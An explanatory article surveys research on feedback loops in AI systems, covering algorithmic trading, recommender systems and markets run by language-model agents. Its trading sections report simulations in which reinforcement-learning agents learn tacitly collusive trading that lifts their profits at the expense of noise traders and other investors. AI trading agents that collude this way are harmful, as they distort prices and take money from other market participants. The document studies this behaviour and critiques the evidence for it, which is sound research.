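*Learning bias* appeared when noise trading was heavy, and also when there were few information-insensitive investors, regardless of the amount of noise trading. With few such investors, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders it sees, so informed agents must trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and noise again dominates the price. Here the agents place small orders because of a mistake.

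### How bad luck locks in a wrong estimate

When an agent buys, its profit falls if noise traders happen to buy too, because they raise the price it pays, and rises if they happen to sell. This luck affects larger orders more. It averages out over many trades, but only if the agent keeps placing large orders.

This example uses invented results for the agents in the table above. One agent always buys 3 units, so the other earns $20 on average by buying 4 and $18 by buying 3. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose buying 3 always earns $18, while buying 4 earns either $40 or nothing, with equal probability. This second agent has a forgetting rate of 0.05, ignores future profits, no longer explores, and starts with correct estimates.

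| Large orders placed | Estimate if all earned nothing | Estimate if all earned $40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| 1 | $19.00 | $21.00 |
| 2 | $18.05 | $21.95 |
| 3 | $17.15 | $22.85 |

After three bad results, the agent values the larger order at $17.15 and switches to the smaller one. The larger order still earns $20 on average, but the estimate stays at $17.15 because the agent no longer places large orders and gets no new results from them. Three good results also produce a wrong estimate, but the agent keeps placing large orders, and later results move the estimate back towards $20. Even then, a long enough run of bad results will eventually push the estimate below $18, and the agent will switch to the smaller order.

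One more test might not bring the agent back to large orders. If it tries a large order at random and earns $40, the estimate rises to $18.29 and the agent returns to large orders. If it earns nothing, the estimate falls to $16.29, and the agent then needs two good results to return instead of one. Slower forgetting does more to prevent the problem. With a forgetting rate of 0.01, it takes eleven bad results in a row from the start to make the agent switch, a 1 in 2,048 chance. With a rate of 0.05, it takes three, a 1 in 8 chance.

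In the actual simulations, profits on small orders also fluctuate, though less, so the bias is only a tendency. Dou and colleagues compare its effect to risk aversion, because the agents avoid actions with variable profits even though their goal doesn't require it.

An experiment on the trained agents supports this account. Dou and colleagues forced one agent to place a larger order than usual for a single period, which raised its profit and lowered the other agent's. With light noise trading, both agents placed large orders in the next period, as price triggers would predict. With heavy noise trading, the first agent went straight back to its usual order and the second did not react. The more profitable order had been available all along, but one good result was not enough to make the first agent return to it.

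In a draft from March 2025, Dou and colleagues reported that faster forgetting also had the expected effect, increasing both the learning bias and the agents' profits. With the same noise but a forgetting rate close enough to zero, exploration led the agents to large orders, though agents that forget this slowly take much longer to learn.

When an agent's estimate for an action is too low, it places orders for other actions instead. It then receives results only about those actions, which never contradict the estimate. This belief loop is unusual because, unlike in double counting, no agent becomes more confident. The false estimate survives only because the agent stops receiving evidence about it.

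The mistake is harder to notice when both agents make it. If only one agent wrongly avoided large orders, it would lose money to its competitor, but when both avoid them, each earns $18 instead of $16. Game theorists call this an experience-based equilibrium, in which each agent's estimates are correct for the actions it takes but may be wrong for those it doesn't.

### Profits and price accuracy

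Dou and colleagues score excess profit on a scale from 0 for ordinary competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. With light noise trading, the agents averaged about 0.75. This corresponds to profits only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a perfect two-agent cartel gains 12.5% when price impact stays the same ($18 against $16 in the illustration). The score fell as noise trading increased, then rose again once learning bias replaced price triggers as the source of the excess profit.

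The average profits and losses per period show who paid. Market makers roughly broke even throughout.

| Noise trading (standard deviation) | Information-insensitive investors | Each agent's profit | Result for information-insensitive investors | Result for noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Many | 54 | −108 | About 0 |
| 100 | Many | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | Many | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |
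| 2 | Few | 0.54 | Negligible | −1.08 |

Only the first row involves price triggers. With many information-insensitive investors, the agents earned about as much from a shared mistake as from disciplining each other.

In both cases, the more the agents' profits exceeded the competitive level, the less orders and prices reflected their private information, and the further the average price was from the asset's true value. Liquidity also fell. Under heavy noise trading, excess profit declined and prices became more accurate as the number of informed agents rose from two to nine. Dou and colleagues warn that a regulator who limited the agents' memory to prevent price triggers could make the learning bias worse.

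It is uncertain how far these results apply to real trading. The agents know the asset's value exactly and learn with a simple table. In the March draft, they also all use the same algorithm with the same settings, and Dou and colleagues suggest that more advanced algorithms could disrupt collusion based on learning bias. Training is also very slow, taking between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle in the simulations. At one period per second of US trading hours, that would take from about three years to more than 8,000 years. A firm could avoid the wait by first training its agents in a simulated market, which Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do.

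Other algorithms may need much less time. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found that a newer type of learning algorithm could reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods. But the agents in that study were two firms setting product prices, and in 36% of simulations they learned punishments strong enough to make a one-period price cut unprofitable. The result is evidence of how quickly agents can learn to collude through punishment, so it doesn't show how quickly a false estimate forms in a noisy financial market.

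In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", arguing that there can be no secret agreement when the researchers themselves rule out agreement and intent. His objection is strongest for learning bias, which Dou and colleagues concede might not count as collusion as earlier research on pricing algorithms used the term. They define collusion by its effects: profits are above the competitive level, and any agent could make a short-term gain at the others' expense by deviating. The choice of word doesn't affect the simulated prices, but it could matter to a court. As of July 2025, the study was a working paper that the *American Economic Review* had asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit.

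### When one agent's exploration misleads the others

*(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) shows that more exploration, which seems the natural remedy for an untested estimate, has a drawback when several agents learn in the same market.

Gufler and colleagues use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates. This lets an agent invest any fraction of its money, instead of picking from a short list of fractions, and apply what it has learned to new situations. The simulated market is fitted to data on ten US stocks. Each agent divides its money between one stock and a riskless asset, and tries to earn the highest return over one period. Returns are partly predictable from public information, and the agents' own purchases move the price.

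For comparison, the researchers calculated what fully informed, rational traders would do with the same information. The agents adjusted their investments in the same direction as those traders would, investing more when public signals were favourable and holding back when their own wealth was large enough to move the price. They also made the market more liquid and returns less predictable, as the rational traders would have.

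The agents adjusted their portfolio shares by the wrong amounts, and the gap between their shares and those of rational traders widened as the agents grew richer or more numerous. Agents with more wealth did not reduce their shares enough, and agents facing more competitors increased theirs too much. The agents earned less, and prices remained more predictable and more sensitive to temporary shocks, than they would have been with rational traders.

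Gufler and colleagues traced the shortfall to exploration. When one agent places a random order, it moves the price that the other agents learn from, and they cannot tell how much of the change came from their own trades. The random orders also stop when training ends. Each agent then trades among competitors that respond to the same public signals as it does, and its estimates, learned while those competitors were experimenting, do not fully allow for this.

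An exploratory trade can correct the estimate of the agent that makes it, but it is noise to the other agents because it carries no information about what a share is worth. In Banerjee's example, by contrast, a diner who follows her own tip gives the other diners information about the restaurants.

These deep-learning agents could not have used price triggers, because Gufler and colleagues gave them no information that depended on past trades. Facing more competitors, they traded too aggressively, while the Q-learning agents studied by Dou and colleagues traded too cautiously. Learning from prices that other learners move can therefore produce errors in either direction, depending on the algorithm and the market. In both studies, an agent's success when tested alone was a poor guide to how a group would do. Tests on historical prices miss this problem because those prices cannot react to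 the agent's orders.

### Common signals and retraining

Agents can also be wrong together because they start from the same data or the same model. A market can turn naive traders' orders into accurate prices if their errors are independent and cancel out. The survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this may not work when agents share an underlying model. For example, agents built on one language model may share a mistake before the first trade.

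Researchers have begun to use language models in trading experiments. Gufler and colleagues cite 2025 work by Lopez-Lira that tests them in several roles, including value investor and market maker. Whether a model can play such a role competently is a separate question from how copies of the same model affect one another.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, offer a mathematical model of a market in which many institutions rely on similar AI systems. Each system receives a signal equal to the asset's true value plus an error, part of which all the systems share. The central quantity is what they call the coupling:

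coupling = (share of institutions using AI × correlation of their signals × strength of feedback) / price impact

The market then multiplies extreme losses by 1 / (1 − coupling). The selling program's effect on its own pace in 2010 had the same mathematical form, and Meng and Chen acknowledge that any model of amplifying feedback produces this form.

*Signal correlation* makes institutions that use AI err in the same direction. *Feedback* means that predictions influence the outcomes they predict. Traders act on a forecast, the price moves, and developers retrain the system on data that include this movement, so the system can appear more accurate than it is. Feedback creates the belief loop in the model. Without it, the coupling is zero and the model has no amplification of this kind, however similar the signals are. *Dependence on AI* erodes people's ability to judge values for themselves,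 which makes a market of similar systems hard to leave.

Meng and Chen prove that, in this model, amplification grows more than proportionally with AI use, and that slowly rising career pressure to adopt AI can cause a sudden jump to near-uniform adoption. They also prove that a broad class of models without a changing skill level cannot produce the lock-in. These theorems hold for any market that meets their assumptions, but they can't show that a real market does.

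In the first result, amplification speeds up because price impact falls as AI use rises. Meng and Chen describe this as an erosion of market depth, but they define price impact as the inverse of depth. By that definition, a falling price impact means a deeper market, which is normally a sign of resilience.

Meng and Chen's claim that AI increases extreme losses by 18% to 54% comes from a calibration that uses estimates of 0.70 for the share of institutions using AI, 0.60 for signal correlation and 0.28 for feedback. The product of these estimates is about 0.12, which would give an increase of 13% if price impact were 1. The published range requires a price impact between roughly 0.34 and 0.78. Meng and Chen infer AI use from the growing similarity of institutions' holdings, which could have other causes. They infer feedback from how long prices stay away from estimates of fundamental value,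 and they say that a causal estimate would require an outside event that disrupted AI predictions.

Meng and Chen also tested one prediction on holdings that 10,957 US institutional managers reported between 2013 and 2024. If AI users share the same errors, the spread of returns among them should be about the same in calm and stressful periods. Among the institutions they classed as AI users, the spread was 1.08 times as large in stressful periods as in calm ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Among the others, it was 1.41 times as large. This fits the model, but they acknowledge that the data are quarterly and cover few crises, so the test could have missed a real difference among AI users.

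### Evidence from live markets

Reinforcement learning is already used in real trading. Dou and colleagues report that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on it, and that large trading platforms offer bots based on it. According to Meng and Chen, the Bank of England, the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, have each identified convergence caused by AI as an emerging risk to the financial system. Gufler and colleagues cite a similar concern from the US Federal Reserve in 2022, that widespread use of similar strategies could impair liquidity during shocks. These warnings describe what could happen and don't measure how often it does.

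In their March draft, Dou and colleagues cite Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, as noting that machines in high-frequency trading were already showing cooperative behaviour without human input. Behaviour that looks cooperative could come from price triggers, learning bias or a common response to news, and the remark does not distinguish between these causes.

Meng and Chen give two market episodes as examples. In August 2024 Japan's Nikkei index fell by 12.4% in a day after a modest change in interest rates, and shares in the ride-hailing company Lyft once jumped 67% in after-hours trading because of a typographical error. Neither is good evidence of a belief loop. In the Nikkei's fall, many traders could have reacted to the same event at once without learning from one another, and the Lyft error, like the false tweet of 2013, came from outside the market.

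A 2024 study by Chen, Peng and Zhou is a closer match. Dou and colleagues cite it as showing that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from the sentiment of small investors who trade on price patterns. Such investors also lose money in most of the simulations with many information-insensitive investors. But this similarity does not establish why the AI-driven strategies profit, since a well-informed agent with accurate estimates could profit from the same investors.

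Gufler and colleagues explain that direct evidence is hard to obtain because market data don't show what prices would have been if the AI traders had not influenced one another. A simulation can supply that baseline. Learning bias adds to the difficulty because its main sign is that agents never place certain orders. A firm could test its own agent for this bias by repeating the forced-order experiment, placing larger orders than the agent recommends and comparing the profits with the agent's estimates. In a noisy market, it would need many such orders and would have to accept losses on some.

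## Recommender systems retrained on the clicks they caused

A *recommender system* is a program that chooses which films, products or videos to show each user. If it underrates an item and stops showing it, it gets no more evidence about that item, like the trading agent that stops placing an order it underrates. The error can also grow, because the recommender may treat the missing clicks as a sign that nobody is interested.

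### One retraining cycle

1. The system estimates how much each user would like each item.
2. It shows the items with the highest estimates.
3. Users click on some of them, and the platform logs the clicks. Items that nobody saw get none.
4. The platform retrains the system on the log, and the new estimates determine what it shows next.

A click is only partly outside evidence. It depends on the user's taste, but also on what the system chose to show.

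An example with invented numbers shows how a small error can grow. Users click on item A 20% of the times they see it, and on item B 22%. The platform first shows each item 500 times. By chance, A gets 104 clicks and B gets 96, although the expected numbers are 100 and 110. The system measures an item's appeal by its share of all clicks so far, which gives A 52%. If the platform always showed both items equally often, A's share would settle at 47.6%.

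From then on, the platform shows only the item with the higher estimate. It shows A 1,000 times per round and logs 200 more clicks on it.

| Rounds of retraining | Clicks on A | Clicks on B | A's estimated share | Error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 104 | 96 | 52% | 4 |
| 1 | 304 | 96 | 76% | 28 |
| 2 | 504 | 96 | 84% | 36 |
| 5 | 1,104 | 96 | 92% | 44 |
| 10 | 2,104 | 96 | 96% | 48 |

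A system that instead divided clicks by displays would start with estimates of 20.8% for A and 19.2% for B. A's estimate would then approach the correct 20%, while B's would stay at 19.2% because B gets no more displays. The error would stop growing, but the system would still rank the items in the wrong order.

Random exploration can correct this ranking. Suppose the platform gives B 5% of the displays, chosen at random. B then gets 50 displays and about 11 clicks per round, and the careful system ranks it above A after five rounds. If A had really been the better item by two percentage points, exploration would have lost the platform only about one click per round. But exploration does not help the system that uses shares of clicks. A gets about 190 clicks per round to B's 11, so its estimated share climbs to 87% after five rounds and keeps rising towards about 94.5%. For exploration to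 work, the platform has to record what it showed as well as what users clicked, and use both in training.

### Why accuracy on logged clicks can mislead

Developers often test a recommender by training it on part of the log and checking how well it predicts the rest. In the example, the system predicts that the next click will be on A. This prediction is correct for 52% of the clicks in the first log and 92% of those in the log after five rounds. If users saw both items equally often, it would be correct only 47.6% of the time throughout. The test score rises because users can click only on what the system shows them, and it shows them A more and more often.

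The problem can also spread from one system to another. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) points out that a test on logged data favours systems similar to the one that was running when users made the clicks. Its example is MovieLens, a research website that recommends films by *collaborative filtering*, which predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar histories. Researchers often compare new recommenders on MovieLens's public data, and Chaney and colleagues expect collaborative filtering to do better on these data than it otherwise would.

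A fairer test uses randomly chosen items. Krauth (2022), in *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems*, scored simulated recommenders on 100,000 random pairs of users and items. In a simulation, the researcher can simply look up what any user would think of any item. A real platform would have to show people many random items to get the same information.

### More sameness without more usefulness

Chaney and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the whole loop in simulated communities of 100 users. Each user had a fixed *utility* for every item, a number for how much the user would gain from it. Users knew on average 98% of this value before choosing, while the recommender started with no information about it and had to learn from their choices.

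In each round, ten new items arrived and every user chose one item they had not chosen before. Users weighed what they knew about an item's utility against its position in their list of recommendations, with the tenth item counting about 16% as much as the first. New items appeared among the recommended ones to represent items people find in other ways.

The researchers tested four common types of recommender:

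- *popularity* ranks items by how many people have chosen them;
- *content filtering* matches the attributes of items to the user's past choices;
- *social filtering* uses the choices of the people a user is connected to;
- *matrix factorisation*, a form of collaborative filtering, describes users and items by a small set of traits learned from past choices.

They also included a random recommender and an ideal one that ranked items by their true utility to each user.

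To isolate the effect of retraining, they ran two schedules. In one, users saw only new items for 50 rounds, the recommender trained once, and the simulation continued for another 50 rounds. In the other, the recommender started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90. (Elsewhere in the paper, they give the length as 1,000 intervals, which fits neither schedule.)

They measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users with 50 items each and 10 in common score 10/90, or 0.11. Because people with similar tastes should often get the same items, the researchers subtracted the score the same two users had under ideal recommendations.

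When the recommenders were trained only once, similar users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, but the excess soon disappeared. With repeated training, all four common recommenders made similar users more alike than the ideal one did, and the excess kept growing without a corresponding gain in utility. The same happened to users paired at random. Recommending by popularity had the largest effect on these pairs and content filtering the smallest. Users who got less utility relative to the ideal generally also became more like their nearest neighbour than they would have under ideal recommendations. This suggests that people with unusual tastes may be harmed more.

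The comparison between the schedules probably overstates the effect of retraining. A recommender trained once could only suggest items that existed when it was trained, and users never chose the same item twice. Its influence would therefore have faded even if its estimates had been as good as those of a retrained recommender.

The comparison with ideal recommendations is more informative. Because the users' tastes were fixed, the extra sameness came from recommendations that did not match those tastes. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting logged choices differently in training, to offset the recommender's influence, could both raise utility and reduce sameness. Later researchers have reused the design. *T-RECS* (2021), a paper on a simulation tool, includes a version of it, and Krauth tested a correction for feedback on a modified version.

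### When the users themselves change

On a real platform, repeated exposure may also change what people like. Someone who watches many cooking videos may become more interested in cooking. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models this process by representing a user's interest in an item as a number that can rise or fall each time the system shows the item.

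"Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems" defines a user's interests as *degenerate* if their distance from the starting values grows without limit, whether towards extreme liking or extreme dislike. In *weak degeneration*, the distance eventually exceeds any given limit but may fall back below it. In *strong degeneration*, it eventually stays above any given limit.

Their main theorems concern an item that the system never stops showing. Apart from a technical condition, weak degeneration requires only a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. Strong degeneration also requires that each display changes interest by at most a fixed amount, and that very high interest keeps rising and very low interest keeps falling, on average by at least some minimum amount per display.

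The condition for weak degeneration is easy to meet, even if interest usually drifts back to normal, because given unlimited time a rare series of chance events will push interest past any limit. This could take far longer than a human lifetime, so strong degeneration is the more worrying result.

A simpler version of the model is deterministic. If interest starts at 1 and each display multiplies it by 1.1, it reaches 2.6 after ten displays and 117 after fifty. If each display multiplies it by 0.9, it shrinks towards zero. Whether interest degenerates therefore depends on how the user reacts, and the recommender can only speed up or slow down the process.

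Jiang and colleagues then simulated a system that showed one user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A click moved the user's interest in an item by a small amount specific to that item, and showing the item without getting a click moved it equally far the other way. The user's interests degenerated faster under a recommender that had access to their exact values at every step than under two learning algorithms that estimated them from clicks, and they degenerated slowest under random recommendations.

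The recommender with exact knowledge drove the user's interests to extremes but represented them correctly at every step, so it had no false belief to reinforce. Chaney and colleagues simulated the opposite case, in which the users' tastes stayed the same but the recommendations failed to match them.

Separating the two effects on a real platform would take two comparisons. The platform could check whether the system is wrong about its users by showing them random items and comparing their clicks with its predictions. It would need to compare its users with similar people who had not received the recommendations to check whether the users have changed. The effects can occur in sequence. A system might wrongly estimate that someone loves cooking videos and show that person little else until they come to love them. The estimate would then be correct, so the first comparison would find no error,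 although the system had caused the change.

Random exploration corrected a wrong estimate in the two-item example, but it works differently when interests can change. When Jiang and colleagues added a little random noise to the rankings of the recommender with exact knowledge, the user's interests degenerated faster. Showing items at random led the system to some whose appeal grew faster than that of the user's first favourites. Larger amounts of noise slowed the degeneration, but even entirely random recommendations did not stop it while the set of items stayed the same.

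A better way to prevent degeneration is to limit how often the user sees each item, which requires a steady supply of new ones. Jiang and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of items must grow at least in proportion to time. They also ran simulations of 10,000 steps that began with 100 items:

| Recommender | Pool grows to 600 items | Pool grows to 50,100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Degeneration stops | Degeneration stops |
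| Upper confidence bound, which tries every new item first | Degeneration stops | Degeneration stops |
| Thompson sampling, which explores new items less | Interests degenerate | Degeneration stops |
| Exact knowledge of interests | Interests degenerate | Interests degenerate |

These runs were too short to show what happens over the unlimited time the theorems cover. The model also has only one user, and its items do not affect one another.

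### User profiles written by a language model

Some newer recommenders use a language model to describe each user, which can introduce errors that have little to do with clicks. Park, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Echoes in the Loop*, followed such errors through repeated rounds of recommendation. They tested three systems:

- one used GPT-4o to write profiles of users and items, including guesses about a person's age, gender and occupation;
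- one used GPT-4o to invent interactions between users and items that had no clicks yet;
- one used OPT-6.7B, a small and old model, to produce the recommended titles directly.

The data came from 5,400 MovieLens users and about 34,000 users who bought books on Amazon. The researchers trained each system on the earlier part of the records and divided the rest into five periods. In each period, the system recommended as many items to each user as that user had really consumed. The simulation then recorded all of these items as consumed and retrained the system on the result. Simulated users therefore could not reject a recommendation or find items on their own.

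MovieLens records users' real age, gender and occupation, so the researchers could check the profiles. They also ran the model twice on the same input to see whether its answers changed.

| Attribute | Wrong in first period | Wrong in last period | Different on a repeat run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 93.4% | 93.1% | 15.4% |
| Age | 73.7% | 73.8% | 21.1% |
| Gender | 25.4% | 25.6% | 1.7% |

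These error rates include both ordinary wrong guesses and invented occupations. For example, many users were labelled "film critics", an occupation that does not exist in the dataset. Repeating the question is a poor way to detect such errors. If 93% of the occupations were wrong and only 15% changed on a second run, at least three quarters of users received the same wrong occupation twice.

The error rates hardly changed over the five periods. The errors came from the language model's first guesses, and the loop preserved them. This is unsurprising, since no new information about anyone's real occupation entered the simulation. The share of users profiled as male also changed little, rising from 85.9% to 86.8% in the film data and falling from 12.4% to 11.9% in the book data.

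The systems' bias towards popular items did grow overall during the five periods. Park and colleagues measured this bias by comparing the popularity of the items each system recommended with that of the items users had consumed. The two systems that used GPT-4o favoured popular items from the start. The system that produced titles directly did not favour them in the first period, probably because it sometimes made titles up. About 4% of the films and 7% of the books it recommended were not in the catalogue.

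The researchers also report growing polarisation. In the film data, the distance between two groups of users in this last system's internal representation rose from 3.73 to 9.29. But they formed the groups from users' positions in the final period and then traced them back to the first, a method biased towards finding a separation that grows over time. The two groups also had nearly identical tastes in film genres, so the increase is not evidence that people's preferences were moving apart.

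A further test suggests that real choices can weaken the loop. For 86% to 92% of users, the past item that the language model attended to most was one the system had recommended in an earlier round. When the researchers replaced half of the recommended items in the log with items users had actually consumed, that share fell to between 45% and 65%. *Recall*, the share of relevant items that a system finds, then rose by 24% between the first and last periods in the film data. Without the real choices, it fell by up to 6%. Attention does not prove influence, and the recommended items were also the most recent, but the change in recall supports the idea that outside evidence slows drift.

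The systems relied on old language models, but when Park and colleagues repeated the profile-writing step with the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-14B, those models also produced occupations outside the dataset's list.

### Variety over time

The loop is strongest when simulated users always accept recommendations. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) varied how often users followed recommendations, from never to always. They simulated two years of Amazon shopping and Last.fm music listening with eight types of recommender, most based on collaborative filtering, and retrained each one every month.

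At the end of the two years, users who followed recommendations more often generally had a more even spread of purchases or listening. But over the course of each simulation, users' consumption became less even, no matter how often they followed recommendations. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this decline to the feedback loop, but it also occurred when users ignored the recommender entirely, so the loop cannot be the only cause. Much of the decline probably comes from how simulated users chose for themselves, since they drew 40% of their options from items they had often consumed before and another 40% from generally popular ones.

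The effect on the whole market is clearer, because it varied with how often users followed recommendations. The researchers measured how unequally purchases were spread across items on a scale from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (extreme concentration). With one recommender on the Amazon data, concentration rose from 0.71 when users ignored recommendations to 0.95 when they always followed them. The changes were much smaller on Last.fm, where one recommender spread listening more widely. The amount a loop concentrates demand therefore depends on the algorithm and the market.

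### Evidence from real platforms

Studies of people using real or realistic platforms give less support to the idea that recommendations quickly change opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with 8,883 people. The team included Chaney and Stewart, who had worked on the 2017 simulation.

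In three of the experiments, participants used a website that resembled YouTube, with recommendations taken from YouTube. They began with an assigned video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose more videos from four options at a time, up to a total of five. For some participants, three of the four options took the same side as the last video, while for others the options were balanced. In the fourth experiment, participants were assigned a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

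The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and for how long, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The experiment could detect some changes in attitude, since the first assigned video did affect moderates. The slanted version was also more one-sided than YouTube's current system, so the result can't be explained by YouTube's recent efforts to make its recommendations less extreme. But sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and the researchers do not rule out effects from longer exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

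Researchers use automated accounts to study the recommender instead of the viewer. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes a study with more than 150 Google accounts. Bots first watched videos from real people's viewing histories, so that YouTube would treat them as those people. According to Liu and colleagues, when bots with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations quickly stopped reflecting the earlier viewing. This suggests that new choices can correct the system's estimate of a user, at least when they differ sharply from the old ones.

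Other audits are less reassuring. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Haroon and others in which videos became slightly but significantly more extreme as automated accounts followed more recommendations. Another study led by Haroon used 100,000 such accounts and concluded that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content.

The evidence on consumption is also mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite field studies in which recommendations reduced the variety of what people listened to, and others in which individuals explored more but total demand became more concentrated. Small effects on political opinion therefore don't show that recommenders have small effects on what people consume.

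### Why simulations and field studies can disagree

Simulations and field studies often measure different things. Chaney and colleagues held tastes fixed and measured which items people chose, while Liu and colleagues measured changes in people's attitudes. A recommender could badly misestimate someone's taste without affecting that person's views on gun control.

Real users also bring in more outside evidence than most simulated ones, because they search, follow links from other websites and subscribe to channels. Even a click on a recommendation may reflect something the user already wanted. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, which they might have searched for anyway. The paper therefore argues that earlier estimates, which counted clicks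 and credited recommenders with 10% to 30% of site activity and revenue, were probably too high. Simulations that assume users consume every recommended item have a similar bias and are likely to overstate how strongly the loop reinforces itself.

Field studies, however, may miss slow effects. The simulated loops ran through as many as 90 rounds of retraining, or two years of purchases, while participants in the YouTube experiments watched for less than an hour, and their choices did not retrain the recommender. These experiments tested how recommendations affect viewers, and the bot audit tested how viewing affects recommendations, but neither tracked the full loop through repeated retraining.

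To test the whole feedback loop, a platform would have to run separately retrained copies of its recommender for separate groups of users, probably for months. Krauth explains that such experiments are rare because they can require work from several engineering teams and may reduce revenue, and because researchers outside the company seldom have access to the data. Even researchers inside the company have to infer users' satisfaction from clicks and ratings, which the recommendations have already influenced.

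## A song market run by language-model agents

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, describe Music Lab, a research website that ran separate copies of the same music market in parallel for 14,341 people. Real platforms rarely do this. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, rebuilt the experiment with language-model agents instead of people.

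### The original experiment with people

Music Lab's visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, saw 48 songs by unknown bands. They could listen to as many as they liked and download a song after rating it. The researchers sent about a fifth of the visitors to an independent world, which showed only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the rest among eight other worlds, which also showed how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the eight worlds listed them in one column with the most downloaded at the top.

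Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent world. Showing download counts made success more unequal. It also made success harder to predict, because the same song did well in some worlds and poorly in others. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

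Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, later concluded that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. A simulation in which popularity influenced only which songs people tried closely reproduced the original results. If this is right, each listener judged the songs they heard independently of the crowd.

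### The version with agents

Hashemi and colleagues used a music generator to create 48 new songs, which made it unlikely that any model had met them in training. The agents received titles and lyrics but no sound. Each agent also had a persona, with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It took one turn in two steps:

1. It saw all 48 titles and picked exactly four.
2. It read the lyrics of those four songs and answered yes or no to whether it would recommend each one.

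Every yes raised that song's count by one before the next agent's turn. The researchers ran 17 separate worlds for each of 13 models:

| Worlds | Agents in each | Recommendation counts | Order of titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 independent | 1,440 | Hidden | Random |
| 8 with counts | 720 | Shown in both steps | Random |
| 8 ranked | 720 | Shown in both steps | Most recommended first |

This makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all. Agents had no memory of other turns and could not exchange messages. Because each agent acted only once, none saw the effects of its own recommendations. The feedback loop arose because all agents in a world used the same model, so its earlier outputs became part of its later inputs.

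### Two measures

*Divergence* measures how far a world's recommendations are from those in the independent world. A song with a share *p* of the recommendations in the first world and *q* in the independent world contributes *p* × log(*p*/*q*), and the divergence is the sum over all songs. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of shares are identical.

*Unpredictability* measures how much songs' shares differ between the influenced worlds. For each song, the researchers averaged the difference in its share over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds, and then averaged the results over the songs.

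A market with two songs, A and B, shows why both measures are needed. Suppose each song gets half the recommendations in the independent world.

| A's share in world 1 | A's share in world 2 | Mean divergence (natural log) | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.37 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.37 | 0.80 |

In the second row, showing the counts always favours A, so the outcome is distorted but predictable. In the third row, the distortion is just as large, but the song that benefits depends on chance.

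With 48 songs, the average difference per song is small even between very different worlds. Multiplying it by 24 gives the percentage of recommendations that would have to move to other songs for one world to match another.

### How far the agents followed the counts

All 13 models departed from their independent baselines in both kinds of influenced world. On average, their divergence was about nine times the human figure with counts alone and about four times with ranking. The ratio was lower with ranking because ranking raised divergence more among people than among models.

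Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The other eight diverged 2.4 times as far with counts alone and 3.2 times as far with ranking. In the ranked worlds, GPT-5 came close to the human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, diverged more than eight times as far.

The multiple of nine may partly reflect the divergence measure, which gives more weight to a rise from a low baseline. In the two-song example, a rise from 50% to 90% gives a divergence of 0.37, but an equally large rise from 10% to 50% gives 0.51. The models' independent worlds were already more concentrated than the human ones (0.45 against 0.19 on the scale from 0, for equal shares, to 1), so more of their songs probably had low baseline shares.

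Unpredictability avoids this problem because it compares the influenced worlds only with one another. By this measure, the gap between models and people is smaller but still clear. The figures below give unpredictability as the percentage of recommendations that would have to move. The human figures are based on values that Krumme and colleagues give for the second Music Lab experiment.

| Population | Two independent groups | Two ranked worlds |
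|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 30% |
| Reasoning models | 6% | 37% |
| Other models | 7% | 70% |

Two groups of agents that could not see the counts gave almost the same answers. When non-reasoning agents could see a ranked list, two worlds running the same model on the same songs typically disagreed on 70% of their recommendations.

Much of this disagreement began with the first few agents. The researchers checked how well the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted those of all later agents in the same world. They compared this with how well songs' shares in the independent world matched their shares under influence. They measured both as correlations, where 1 would mean a perfect match.

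| Population | Counts only: independent appeal | Counts only: first 30 | Ranked: independent appeal | Ranked: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
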